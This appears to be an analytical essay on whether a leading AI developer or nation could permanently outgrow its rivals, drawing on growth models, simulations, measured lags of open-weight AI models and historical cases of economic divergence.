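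The disagreement was largely about how fast physical capital, such as factories, robots and power stations, could double. Davidson agreed that a leader could outgrow the world if it had more than half of the physical capital useful for growth within six months of the end of the software explosion. He doubted that anyone could know whether doubling times would fall below three months so soon. If a country starts with a quarter of the world's physical capital and everyone else's stays constant, it must triple its stock to match theirs. With a doubling time of three months, its stock quadruples in six months, which is enough. With a doubling time of one year, its stock grows by only 41% in that period. A country that starts with 5% must double its stock about every six weeks to draw level within six months.

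The requirement is higher still for a single company. In Davidson's original example, a company with $1 trillion of physical capital has nine months to overtake the rest of the world, which he estimates has $400 trillion. It would need to double its capital every month, and he bet against this because he expected a doubling time of about a year just after AGI. He later decided that he should have measured from the end of the software explosion, when the AI would be much better at designing robots. In the scenarios he then found most plausible, the company had a lead of about six months, $250 billion of capital and a doubling time that began at about a month and kept falling. To overtake the rest of the world, it would need an average doubling time of about 17 days. He still bet against it, though less confidently.

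Kokotajlo thought it more than 5% but less than 50% likely that superintelligent AI could build something like self-replicating nanobots within three months, and Davidson agreed that the probability was above 5%. If robot factories double only once a year, as *The industrial explosion* estimates for existing technology, a six-month lead is half a doubling and leaves the follower at 71% of the leader's size. Kokotajlo's claim therefore depends on having, almost immediately, machines that replicate several times faster than any factory could today.

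They also disagreed about how much of its profits the leader would have to share with existing companies. Davidson thought a firm like ASML could demand a large part, because it could wait six months and deal with the second-best AI project instead. Kokotajlo replied that the leader might buy the company, hack it, bribe its staff or go to its suppliers. Davidson expected that to delay the leader by months, since much of ASML's knowledge is offline or in people's heads. But he conceded that waiting would no longer be an option if the leader sabotaged every rival AI project, and called this Kokotajlo's strongest argument.

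### A model of two blocs

Davidson's equation has only one quantity, output, while Sytsma follows three gaps between a leading bloc and a following one: the quality of their AI technology, how widely they deploy it, and the hardware they have to run it on. The gaps are logarithms of ratios, so when a gap doubles, the ratio between the blocs is squared.

When hardware is plentiful, and once the leader's initial advantages have faded, two equations determine whether the lead grows:

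yearly change in technology gap = a × technology gap + b × deployment gap

yearly change in deployment gap = p × technology gap − q × deployment gap

Copying lowers a. If a is negative, the technology gap tends to close. If a is positive, better AI speeds up the leader's own research by more than copying helps the follower. The number b measures how much the leader learns from using its AI widely, and p measures how strongly better AI encourages wider use. The number q is the rate at which the deployment gap would close by itself.

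The gaps grow without limit if

b × p > −a × q.

This condition always holds when a is positive, because the right-hand side is then negative. This is Sytsma's version of an intelligence explosion. But the lead can also widen when a is negative. Suppose each gap would shrink by 20% a year on its own, so the right-hand side is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. If b and p are both 0.1, their product is 0.01 and the gaps close. If both are 0.3, the product is 0.09 and the gaps widen, because wider use improves the technology, and better technology widens use, faster than copying can close either gap. Sytsma calls this a development flywheel.

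Hardware adds another loop. A leader can't deploy more AI than its hardware can run, which slows it down at first. But its higher income pays for more hardware, which allows wider use of AI, better technology and still higher income. If the loop is strong enough, scarce hardware ends up protecting the leader, because the follower can't afford to build as much.

Sytsma uses the term "decisive economic advantage" for a situation in which such feedback keeps widening the gap. A leader can have this advantage while the gap is still small, and without being able to coerce anybody.

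### What the simulations found

Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with randomly chosen parameters. The leader had a head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months, during which outside advantages widened all three gaps. These advantages then faded. In the most extreme case, a two-year head start put the leader about sevenfold ahead in a given dimension. In half the runs, investment responded to higher productivity at once (fast capital), and in the other half it built up gradually through saving (slow capital). The table gives the percentage of runs in which the blocs converged and the percentage in which the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years.

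| Head start | Converged, fast capital | 100-fold gap, fast capital | Converged, slow capital | 100-fold gap, slow capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20.4% | 45.8% | 23.6% | 38.8% |
| 6 months | 20.2% | 52.8% | 22.2% | 44.8% |
| 12 months | 20.6% | 56.6% | 20.0% | 45.6% |
| 24 months | 21.6% | 62.0% | 20.2% | 58.4% |

A 100-fold gap after 20 years is extreme, because a leader starting from equality would have to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower throughout. The gap reached that size in 2,024 runs. Of these, 1,942 (96%) included self-reinforcing AI progress and took about ten years on average. The other 82 took a median of about 14.5 years. Eighty of them got there by reinvesting income in hardware, and two through the flywheel alone. The flywheel seldom produces such a gap by itself because wider deployment soon runs into a shortage of hardware.

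In the remaining runs, between 16% and 38% of the total depending on the row, the gap was still widening after 20 years but hadn't reached 100-fold. Sytsma also counts these as decisive economic advantages, but on average the leader's income was only about 30% above the follower's. At today's growth rates, that is roughly a nine-year lead, which few people would call decisive.

### How far the results depend on the draws

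The head start makes almost no difference to how many runs converge. Once the initial advantages have faded, every change in the equations is proportional to the gaps, so a larger starting gap makes everything proportionally larger but can't turn a shrinking gap into a growing one. The head start only affects how soon a growing gap becomes enormous. Even so, the steady 20% is not evidence that early leads don't matter.

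The 20% of runs that converged depends on how Sytsma chose the parameters. He drew the parameter *a*, the feedback from the technology gap to its own growth, uniformly from −0.30 to 0.50. A positive value means that self-reinforcing progress outpaces copying, so the run must diverge. Positive values cover 0.50 of the 0.80 range, so 62.5% of runs were bound to diverge from the outset. Slightly more than half of the other 37.5% converged.

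The lower end of the range comes from studies of how quickly research loses its value. The upper end is closer to guesswork. Sytsma starts from an estimate that AI software now improves at a continuous rate of about 140% a year, and supposes that automated research would make this four times faster. He then assumes that half of the improvement matters for the quality of technology and that a quarter of the extra speed survives copying:

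0.25 × 0.5 × (4 − 1) × 1.4 = 0.53,

which he rounds down to 0.50. If a tenth survived copying instead of a quarter, the upper end would be 0.21. There is also a problem with what the product measures. It gives the speed at which the leader would pull away, whereas a is that speed divided by the size of the existing gap. The two are equal only when the leader's technology is about 2.7 times as good as the follower's.

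About 2,500 of the 4,000 draws should have had a positive a, and 1,942 of those (78%) led to a 100-fold gap. Of the other 1,500 or so, 82 (about 5%) did. Someone who accepted all of Sytsma's other ranges but gave self-reinforcing progress only a one-in-ten chance of outpacing copying would therefore expect a 100-fold gap in about 13% of cases. The overall figure of 51% largely reflects how often he assumed such progress would outpace copying.

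Sytsma warns that the simulations are not forecasts, but in his summary of the study he concludes that decisive dynamics "do not require exceptional assumptions" because 40 to 60% of runs reached a 100-fold gap. The frequencies can't show this, because a uniform draw makes a strong intelligence explosion as likely as none, a substantial assumption that most economists would reject.

The model also has no physical limits. If a is 0.50, the technology gap doubles at least every 17 months or so. Since the gap is a logarithm, a twofold advantage becomes fourfold, then 16-fold, then 256-fold in little more than four years. The hyperbolic curve describes how a single economy could grow that fast, but nothing in this model connects the gap to what either bloc could physically build. Sytsma acknowledges that if copying became easier as the gap grew, the gap would be very large but finite instead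 of growing forever. He also leaves out trade between the blocs, which is the first of Davidson's objections, and assumes that AI can replace people completely and does what its owners want.

He then tested what a follower could do once the leader's income was five times its own. The strongest policy slowed both the leader's research and its hardware construction. Among runs heading for a 100-fold gap, it prevented the gap in 93% of those without self-reinforcing progress but only 12% of those with it. The 12% figure depends heavily on how he defined the policy, which lowers a by 0.06. If a lies between 0 and 0.50, a cut of that size makes it negative about 12% of the time. A policy that helped the follower copy faster would also lower a, and nothing in the model rules out a larger cut. Whether a larger cut is possible depends on how quickly rivals copy AI models, robots and factories in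 practice.

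## Measured copying delays set against doubling times

The longest record of copying delays comes from older technologies. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2018) traces 25 of them, from steamships to the internet, through more than 130 countries over two centuries. Adoption delays in poor countries have moved closer to those in rich countries, but poor countries use the technologies less intensively once they arrive, and that gap has widened. The record for AI covers only a few years, but some of the quantities involved already double within months, so even a short lag can amount to a whole doubling.

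### Arrival and intensity of use

For each technology and country, Comin and Mestieri fit a curve to the amount in use over time. The curve's sideways shift measures the adoption lag, and its height measures the intensity of use. If a country gets the telephone 20 years late but then takes it up in the usual way, it has the usual curve, shifted 20 years to the right. The curve is lower for a country that gets the telephone on time but ends up with a quarter as many as other economies of its size.

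An adoption lag ends when the technology arrives, so it can be much shorter than the imitation lag. Suppose the number of mobile phones in a rich country doubles every two years. A poor country gets its first phones two years later, and from then on has a quarter as many as the rich country had two years earlier. The late start puts it one doubling behind, and the low intensity of use puts it two more behind, so it has an eighth as many phones as the rich country. Even if phones had arrived in both countries at the same time, the poor country would have only a quarter as many. It will also have a quarter as many once the number of phones levels off in both countries, because the late start will no longer matter.

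Comin and Mestieri find that differences in adoption lags account for a significant part of the divergence in incomes during the nineteenth century, while differences in intensity of use account for the divergence during the twentieth. The formula for a late acceleration may explain the shift. Growth in the leading countries sped up in the nineteenth century, and a country that gets an extra 1.5 percentage points of growth 50 years late ends up with 47% of the income it would have had without the delay. Since then, growth in the leading countries has been fairly steady and arrival lags have shrunk, so late arrival can't explain why incomes kept diverging.

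In a working-paper version, Comin and Mestieri put the two patterns into a growth model and found that together they account for 80% of the divergence between rich and poor countries since 1820. The arrival lag shortened in the twentieth century while the leaders' doubling time hardly changed, so the lag must also have fallen when measured in doublings. The lag until a technology is used equally effectively may well have grown.

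### How far followers trail in AI

The best-documented followers in AI are open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Many of the strongest are Chinese. Researchers usually measure an open-weight model's lag from the date when a closed model, which customers can use only through its owner, first scored as well on the same tests.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka 2026) measures this delay with an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis that keeps one scale across several years. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached Kimi's score 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi's lag was 64 days when its weights came out on 4 November, and it grew by a day each day because no better open model replaced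 Kimi. Lags measured on release day therefore show followers when they are closest to the leader.

Epoch AI, a research organisation, avoids this problem by averaging over every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. It combines many benchmarks into one score and finds that open-weight models were four months behind on average. This figure counts an open model as having caught up unless the closed one is significantly better. If the open model's best estimate has to be higher, the average lag is six months. The average gap in scores suggests an even longer lag. It was eight points, which Epoch compares to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, released more than eight months apart.

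The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), also arrived at eight months when it tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. It treats models like students sitting an exam, and estimates an ability for each model and a difficulty for each question from

chance of success = 1/(1 + e^−(ability − difficulty)).

CAISI then converts the abilities into points, where each additional 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds are about 12 times as high. If DeepSeek's model solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 solves it about 93% of the time.

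On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose for its own report, the same model looked only two months behind. CAISI had committed to its tests in advance and included some that are not public. DeepSeek scored 90% to GPT-5.5's 96% on a well-known set of science questions, but 44% to 78% on an unpublished test of translating software between programming languages. *How far behind are open models?* finds a similar split across 17 benchmarks, with open models eight to ten months behind on private tests and four to six months behind on public ones.

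Developers can tune a model to tests they have seen, and Epoch thinks the makers of open-weight models plausibly do this more. Epoch and Raschka both point out that leading companies also keep some of their best models to themselves. Both problems make the published lags too short, so the longer estimates are probably more accurate.

The lag also varies by skill. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) estimated in *The Epoch Brief* that open-weight models were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers a joint American and British evaluation of an earlier Moonshot model, including a test of its ability to turn known software flaws into working attacks. Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reports that the model scored 32.2% overall, against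 an average of 76.2% for the top American models. Yet on Raschka's general measure, it was only 95 days behind at release.

### How fast AI quantities double

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, rates software tasks by how long they take a human expert. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a model's 50% time horizon is the length of task at which it should succeed half the time. The longest horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025 (METR, 2026). *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) gives doubling times of about 185 days for 2024 and 135 days for 2025 before August. Most recently, Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) fits trends to METR's data and gets doubling times of 5.5 months for closed models and 3.9 months for open ones.

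*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans, and the doubling times changed by less than 10%. It is more doubtful that every doubling represents the same amount of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) finds that moving from three-minute tasks to 30-minute ones is much easier for AI than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. METR also warns that its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

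The doubling time for task length may since have become much shorter. METR spent part of October 2026 studying how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises the result as capabilities advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to three times. If task length were also growing twice as fast, it would now double in under three months.

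Computing capacity grows more slowly. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the amount added each quarter has doubled every nine months since 2024. If additions continue at that pace, the total stock will eventually double about every nine months too. In 2023 additions grew about sixfold, a doubling time of less than five months.

### Lags in doublings

The table divides each lag by the doubling times of task length and new computing capacity.

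| Measurement | Lag | In doublings of task length (5.5 months) | In doublings of new computing capacity (9 months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, open-weight models, January–May 2026 | 4 months | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Epoch AI, stricter test, January–May 2026 | 6 months | 1.1 | 0.7 |
| CAISI, DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | 8 months | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| Mozilla, open models, September 2026 | 4.4 months | 0.8 | 0.5 |
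| Mantell and Stewart, cybersecurity, October 2026 | 6.5 months | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| Raschka, Kimi K3.1 Pro, 3 December 2026 | 3.1 months | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Raschka, Amazon Ergo, 3 December 2026 | 5.8 months | 1.1 | 0.6 |

Followers are between half a doubling and one and a half doublings behind in task length, so they can manage tasks between 68% and 37% as long as the leader's. Across the table, relative size ranges from about 80% to 37%. At today's rate of economic growth, a follower would have to be eight years behind to fall to 80% and about 36 years to fall to 37%.

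Mozilla's figure for task length is the most consistent entry because both the lag and the doubling time come from METR's data. Using the same formula, Mozilla calculates that closed models can handle tasks 1.74 times (2^0.8) as long as open models can. The other entries divide a lag in benchmark scores by the doubling time of something else.

### Whether lags have shrunk as progress sped up

A follower keeps its size relative to the leader only if its lag shrinks in proportion to the doubling time. Epoch AI earlier estimated that open-weight models lagged by an average of three months between January 2023 and October 2025. With task length doubling every seven months, that lag was 0.43 doublings. When the doubling time fell to 5.5 months, the lag would have had to shrink to 2.4 months to remain at 0.43 doublings. Epoch's average for early 2026 was instead four months, or 0.73 doublings,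 so relative size fell from 74% to 60%.

The change from three months to four is small compared with the uncertainty in either figure, and other data suggest the lag is shrinking. *How far behind is open-source AI?* also compares each record-setting open model with the earliest closed model at its level. It gives a lag of 9.8 months for DeepSeek V3 in December 2024 and 3.4 months for the best open model in mid-2026. At the doubling times for those periods, the lag fell from 1.6 doublings to 0.6. Mozilla's fit also implies that the gap is closing, because it has open models doubling every 3.9 months and closed ones every 5.5. At those rates, the gap would have been 1.7 doublings a year earlier and would disappear in about 11 months.

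Much depends on where the comparison starts. DeepSeek V3 marked the widest gap in that series. A month later the same company released DeepSeek-R1, which by Raschka's count was only 130 days behind. *How far behind are open models?* puts the smallest gap at about that time, so a series that starts with R1 shows followers losing ground. Raschka's release-day lags show no steady trend:

| Open-weight model | Weights released | Lag at release | Doubling time of task length | Lag in doublings | Relative size |
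|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 71 days | 185 days | 0.4 | 77% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 130 days | 135 days | 1.0 | 51% |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 95 days | 167 days | 0.6 | 67% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | November 2026 | 64 days | 167 days | 0.4 | 77% |
| Amazon Ergo | December 2026 | 175 days | 167 days | 1.0 | 48% |

Between 2023 and 2026, the lag grew when measured against the doubling time of task length but shrank when measured against that of new computing capacity. New capacity doubled in less than five months in 2023 and now takes nine months to double. A three-month lag in 2023 was therefore about 0.6 doublings of capacity, while a four-month lag in 2026 is about 0.4.

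It isn't yet clear from these records whether copying speeds up along with progress. The doubling time of task length has fallen by a factor of at most 1.6, from about seven months to between 4.4 and 5.5, while two sets of tests put the same DeepSeek model two and eight months behind. With data this noisy, the lag could be constant or could be shrinking in proportion to the doubling time. If METR is right that progress has doubled in speed since October 2025, the next year or two should give a clearer answer. At that speed, Epoch's four-month lag would have to fall to about 1.5 months for followers to be as close, in doublings, as they were in its earlier three-month estimate.

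There are some signs that copying is getting harder. METR was able to publish its main conclusions about Anthropic, but it reports in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it had removed confidential details that might help its rivals progress faster. Kokotajlo expected this sort of secrecy from leading projects. Ahmed (2026) reports in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that export controls and a crackdown on distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs, could leave Chinese models up to nine months behind. A nine-month lag would be 1.6 doublings of task length at the present rate, and more if progress has sped up.

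### Shares of chips, use and revenue

The formula can also be checked against followers' share of computing capacity. Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI computing capacity has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, according to Bogaart and colleagues. If China trailed the United States by eight months but was otherwise equal, and capacity doubled every nine months, China would have 35% of their combined total instead of 12%. The American stock is about seven times as large as China's, which corresponds to 2.8 doublings, or a lead of about 26 months.

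The United States and China differ in their access to chips as well as in timing. American companies can buy as many of the best chips as they can pay for, while export controls restrict what Chinese companies can buy. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, cites trade data suggesting that $3 billion worth of chips were smuggled into China through Malaysia. Chinese companies can also rent computing power abroad. Even so, China is some two years behind in chips but only a few months behind in models, which is good evidence that ideas and methods spread faster than hardware.

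Use and revenue depend on price as well as quality. Mozilla finds that the best open model trails the closed leader by three points on one index, at 60% of the price. If the two were used equally, the open model would bring in 37.5% of their combined revenue. Another open model in Mozilla's comparison costs 30% as much as a closed rival, and with equal use it would bring in 23%. A follower can therefore have a much larger share of use than of revenue. But followers aren't cheaper on every task. CAISI found DeepSeek V4 Pro cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini, a small American model of similar ability, on five of seven benchmarks but up to 41% more expensive on the other two.

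Many customers don't need the best model. Mozilla finds that either open or closed models will do for tasks of less than eight hours. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) expects open models to win a growing share of repetitive automation work, where price matters more. Attackers may not need the best model either. Bogaart and colleagues describe a test in which the open-weight model GLM 5.3 built working attacks on six recent versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. It did so by studying security fixes that had not yet reached users, so it only needed to be faster than the updates, however far it trailed the frontier.

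Only the newest models can do the tasks at the other end of the market. Interconnects argues that the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible, so open models are always catching up. A follower earns nothing from such a task until it can do it, and by then the price may have collapsed. Stewart reports that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than prices did for any earlier transformative technology.

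A follower one week behind would earn nothing if all revenue came from tasks that only the leader could do. But even a follower a year behind could win every customer by charging less if all revenue came from tasks that both could do. The formula leaves out both effects because it describes two groups growing along the same path and doesn't model competition for buyers. A follower's revenue share could therefore match the prediction by coincidence, or differ greatly from it even when the formula is right about capabilities. Revenue still matters for the next round of development because it pays for chips and research, and a follower that competes mainly on price has less to reinvest.

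### From benchmark lags to output

Open-weight models have almost eliminated the adoption lag for those who want to use them. A company in Lagos can download Kimi K3.1 Pro on the same day as one in San Francisco. The number of copies each can run depends on its chips and electricity, and its gains depend on how far it has reorganised its work. These are differences in intensity of use, and in Comin and Mestieri's data such differences widened as arrival lags converged.

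A lag in output may therefore be much longer than a lag on benchmarks, but only the difference between the leader's and the follower's delays in putting models to use adds to it. Suppose the follower's models are four months behind, and its firms take three years to put a new model to good use while the leader's take two. The extra year and the four months add up to an imitation lag in output of 16 months. In an economy that doubles every 25 years, that is 0.05 doublings, which makes the follower about 4% smaller than the leader. If output doubled as fast as AI computing capacity does now, the same lag would leave the follower at 29% of the leader's size.

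## Whether lost share is recovered

A follower that falls to half the leader's size during a boom can regain almost all of the loss once the boom ends. It reaches each stage later than the leader, so it is still growing fast after the leader has slowed. The loss becomes permanent only if the boom never ends, if the follower never finishes copying, or if the leader uses its larger size to take something it can keep.

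### Recovery after a temporary boom

For a follower that is always L years behind,

relative size = leader's output L years ago/leader's output today,

which depends only on how much the leader has grown in the last L years. Earlier growth has no effect, however fast it was.

Suppose output doubles every 25 years and the follower is one year behind. The leader's output then starts doubling every year, and after ten years it goes back to doubling every 25 years. The follower does the same a year later.

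| Years since the boom began | Leader's output | Follower's output | Relative size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 97 | 97% |
| 1 | 200 | 100 | 50% |
| 5 | 3,200 | 1,600 | 50% |
| 10 | 102,400 | 51,200 | 50% |
| 10.5 | 103,829 | 72,408 | 70% |
| 11 | 105,279 | 102,400 | 97% |

The follower loses nearly half its relative size in the first year and regains it in the eleventh, when it doubles for the last time while the leader grows by only 2.8%. Latham-Proença's general condition is that the gap closes if the extra growth adds up to a finite total over all time. In his central scenario, a ten-year delay leaves a country with a fifth of the income it would otherwise have had. If the boost then stopped, the country would recover to 45% of that income in five years and close the rest of the gap in another five.

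Recovery takes exactly one lag here because the lag is fixed. It takes longer in the Nelson–Phelps model, where a follower closes a fixed fraction of the gap each year. If that fraction is a tenth, the follower falls from 78% of the leader's level to 13% during the same ten-year boom. It then needs more than five years to regain half of what it lost, and after 20 years it is at 73%. Under the logistic rule that Benhabib and Spiegel found to fit the data better, a wide gap does not make copying any faster. The follower then falls from 72% to 0.2% during the boom and needs more than 80 years to get back to half its old relative size. Both followers recover eventually, but for decades the second would be too weak to resist the leader.

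### Four futures after the transition

Latham-Proença's model stops once the gap has reached a factor of about five. Coefficient Giving lists four ways the story could continue:

- The plateau: growth stays high everywhere, and the gap stays at about fivefold.
- The fade: the boost turns out to be temporary. Growth slows in the leading economies first, and the others catch up while they still have the end of the boost to come.
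- The singularity: the boost keeps growing, and so does the gap.
- The convergence: poorer countries grow faster than the leading ones after the transition, and the gap closes while growth is still high.

Latham-Proença thinks people could rightly dismiss the gap as a blip only in the convergence. Even in the fade, billions of people would live for years on a fraction of the income they could have had. The convergence requires growth to come from ideas that anyone can copy for free, but he expects growth to come from machines, which have owners, prices and shipping delays. He finds the singularity too hard to analyse, because an early gap might determine who writes the rules, or incomes might become so high that differences no longer mattered.

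He measures welfare, so every year of lower income counts as a loss. A few poor years matter for long-run influence only if they have lasting effects, and a follower in the fade might lose nothing.

A permanent plateau is hard to reconcile with physical limits. Davidson notes in his Forethought essay on outgrowing the world that less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. Capturing all the sun's energy would multiply the supply about a billionfold, or 30 doublings. That would take 30 years if output doubled every year and two and a half years if it doubled every month. Better technology could get more from the same energy, but Davidson expects technology to reach its limits too. A leader that had relied only on better technology would then stop growing, and the others would catch up. So unending fast growth is probably the least likely way for a loss to become permanent,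 although with yearly doubling a follower could still spend 30 years at half its rival's size.

### Claims, purchases and unfinished copying

A leader can keep its advantage by claiming resources that nobody owns yet. Suppose both groups claim minerals or land in proportion to their output during the ten-year boom, and nothing is left to claim by the end. The follower has produced half as much as the leader in that time, so it gets a third of the total. A year later its output is back to 97% of the leader's, but it still owns only a third of the resources. If production later depends on those resources, the follower will fall behind again.

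The result depends heavily on when the resources run out. Because output doubles every year, each group makes about half its claims in the tenth year. If the resources lasted for another ten years of slow growth, the follower would end up with 47% of them. If output instead doubled every month during a two-year boom, a follower one year behind would claim about one unit for every 4,000 the leader claimed.

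The leader could also buy what the follower owns. Davidson asks whether American companies could eventually buy most of the world's physical capital, though he calculates that even $1 trillion a year would buy little of it. Selling at a fair price doesn't make the follower poorer, but it could lose out by selling when prices are lowest, before its assets have grown as expected.

Suppose output is proportional to assets, and at the end of year ten the follower swaps half its assets for some of the leader's that have the same output at the time. Over the next year, the assets the follower gave up double, while those it received grow by 2.8%. The follower ends the year at 60% of the leader's size, when it would have reached 97% without the swap. If it had foreseen the doubling, it would have asked for twice as many of the leader's assets in exchange.

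Finally, the follower may never finish copying. If it gets nine of the ten doublings and then stops, it stays at 49% of the leader's size. Each doubling it misses halves its final relative size. Latham-Proença points out that a lag of any length cannot represent this kind of permanent shortfall. He also reports that in Comin and Mestieri's data, after a technology arrives, non-Western countries use it on average only 47% as intensively as Western ones, a shortfall of about one doubling.

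### Britain, its rivals and its colonies

Several large gaps in history can be compared with these mechanisms. The economic historian Angus Maddison's estimates in *World GDP, 20 Countries and Regional Totals, 0–1998 A.D.* give the following percentages of world output.

| Country | 1700 | 1820 | 1870 | 1913 | 1950 | 1973 | 1998 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 2.9 | 5.2 | 9.1 | 8.3 | 6.5 | 4.2 | 3.3 |
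| United States | 0.1 | 1.8 | 8.9 | 19.1 | 27.3 | 22.0 | 21.9 |
| Japan | 4.1 | 3.0 | 2.3 | 2.6 | 3.0 | 7.7 | 7.7 |
| China | 22.3 | 32.9 | 17.2 | 8.9 | 4.5 | 4.6 | 11.5 |
| India | 24.4 | 16.0 | 12.2 | 7.6 | 4.2 | 3.1 | 5.0 |

The early figures are rough. In *The World Economy, 1–2001 AD* (2003), Maddison himself warns that those from before 1820 involve more conjecture and acknowledges that some historians judge the relative standing of Asia and Europe very differently. Broadberry, in *The Industrial Revolution and the Great Divergence*, describes much of the data before 1870 as guesswork. The broad movements in the table are large enough to hold even with considerable error, but the exact multiples may be off.

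Davidson says Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and he suggests that a similar rise could take the United States from a quarter of world output to about 70%. His figure matches Maddison's table only if the count starts in 1500, when Britain's share was 1.1%. Between 1700 and 1870 the share rose about threefold. If American output rose relative to everyone else's by as much as Britain's did in that later period, the United States would have about 53% of world output, barely the majority that Davidson thinks it needs to outgrow the rest.

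By 1998 Britain's share was close to its 1700 level. In a model with a fixed lag, followers recover lost share when the leader slows down, but Britain hardly slowed. Its output grew by about 2% a year in the 50 years before 1870 and 1.9% a year over the next 128 years. It lost share because other countries began to grow faster than it did, as in Latham-Proença's convergence.

Much of that share went to the United States, which was not a follower regaining what it had once held. Settlers had taken most of a continent from peoples with weaker weapons and no immunity to European diseases. The technology that gave the settlers their advantage spread around the world long ago, but their land claims have lasted and Native Americans have not recovered the land. Those claims did not secure the British state's share, since most of its American colonies had broken away by 1783.

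India's share of world output fell from 16% in 1820 to 4.2% in 1950. Britain ruled much of India for most of that period and could set the terms on which Indians traded and paid taxes. Historians disagree about how much of the decline British rule caused. British rule ended in 1947, but half a century later India had regained very little of its lost share.

### The recovery of East Asia

Japan quickly recovered part of its lost share. Between 1950 and 1973 its output grew by about 9% a year while American output grew by nearly 4%, so Japanese output rose from 11% to 35% of the American level. Japan had shortened its lag by adopting existing technology, and the gap narrowed without a slowdown in the United States. The recovery then stopped, and in 1998 Japanese output was still 35% of American output.

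South Korea does not appear separately in Maddison's table. A chart in the Forethought essay shows its income per person rising from far below Japan's after the Second World War to about the same level in 2022, when China's was still less than half as high.

China is the best evidence that a very long delay need not be permanent. Its output grew by only 5% between 1820 and 1950, while world output grew almost eightfold. By 1998 it had regained about a quarter of the share it had lost, and it has gained more since. Between 2016 and 2024, income per person grew by 5.3% a year in China and 1.9% in the United States, according to World Bank figures cited by Latham-Proença. China had kept most of its land and people through more than a century of stagnation, and when it began to industrialise rapidly it could use methods that others had already developed.

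All three countries caught up by copying faster than the leaders could invent. That was possible when the leading economies took decades to double. Outgrowing a leader that doubled every year would be much harder, so these recoveries don't show that a follower could catch up before a boom ended.

### Mali's unfinished catch-up

Mali fell further behind Britain. It was five times poorer in 1800 and is 25 times poorer today, according to Coefficient Giving's figures. There is no direct estimate for Mali from before 1950, so the 1800 ratio relies on figures for West Africa and could plausibly be anything from four to six.

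The modern ratio seems too high. HistorySaid's *Mali* puts 2024 income per person, adjusted for local prices, at $3,315 in Mali and $85,810 in the United States, a ratio of 26. Britain's figure is roughly $60,000, about 18 times Mali's. So Mali has fallen behind Britain by a further factor of about three and a half since 1800, rather than five. The present gap is far wider at market exchange rates, because prices in Mali are low. Trading Economics' *Mali GDP per capita PPP* gives a lower figure for Mali, $2,911, but in 2021 prices, which lower Britain's figure as well.

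Other poor countries followed a similar course. Bolt, Timmer and van Zanden (2014), in *GDP per capita since 1820*, find that the richest countries were about five times as rich as the poorest in 1820 and more than 30 times as rich in 1950. Our World in Data now puts the ratio at more than 50, although the two comparisons may not cover the same countries. Bolt and her co-authors attribute the recent fall in global inequality to China and India.

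Late arrival of technology explains only a small part of Mali's position. Latham-Proença uses Comin and Mestieri's estimates to compare the fastest tenth of countries with the slowest. The slowest tenth got personal computers and the internet about six years later and mobile phones about eight years later. At 2% growth, being eight years behind reduces a country's income by 15%. The difference across all 25 technologies was 74 years, which would make the slow country about 4.4 times poorer, far less than 18 times.

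The rest must have other causes, such as using the technologies less once they arrive. Mali is therefore closer to the follower that misses some of the doublings than to the one that has them late. The gap shows no sign of closing in the region as a whole. Income per person in sub-Saharan Africa fell by about 0.3% a year between 2016 and 2024.

### Whether AI could make a lead permanent

Past leaders lost their positions for reasons that advanced AI might remove. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), by the philosopher William MacAskill, compares history to a roulette wheel, which is unpredictable while it spins but eventually leaves the ball in one slot. Rulers died, their successors held different values, and new inventions helped rival powers. If these sources of change ended, whoever held power at the time could keep it.

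MacAskill describes how a dominant power might make its constitution permanent. It would train an AGI to understand and enforce the constitution, and build its police and military robots to obey that AGI. It would also keep copies of the original AGI in several places. As the working systems learned and changed, it could reload an original to check that they still had the same goals. Two countries could enforce a treaty in the same way, if each could verify what the other's machines would do.

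He adds that rulers might stop ageing or design the next generation to agree with them, and that no invention would upset the balance of power once society had discovered nearly everything. This last point partly undermines the hopeful result for followers. Their output recovers when the leader reaches the limits of technology and stops growing, but those limits would also remove one way challengers have unseated leaders.

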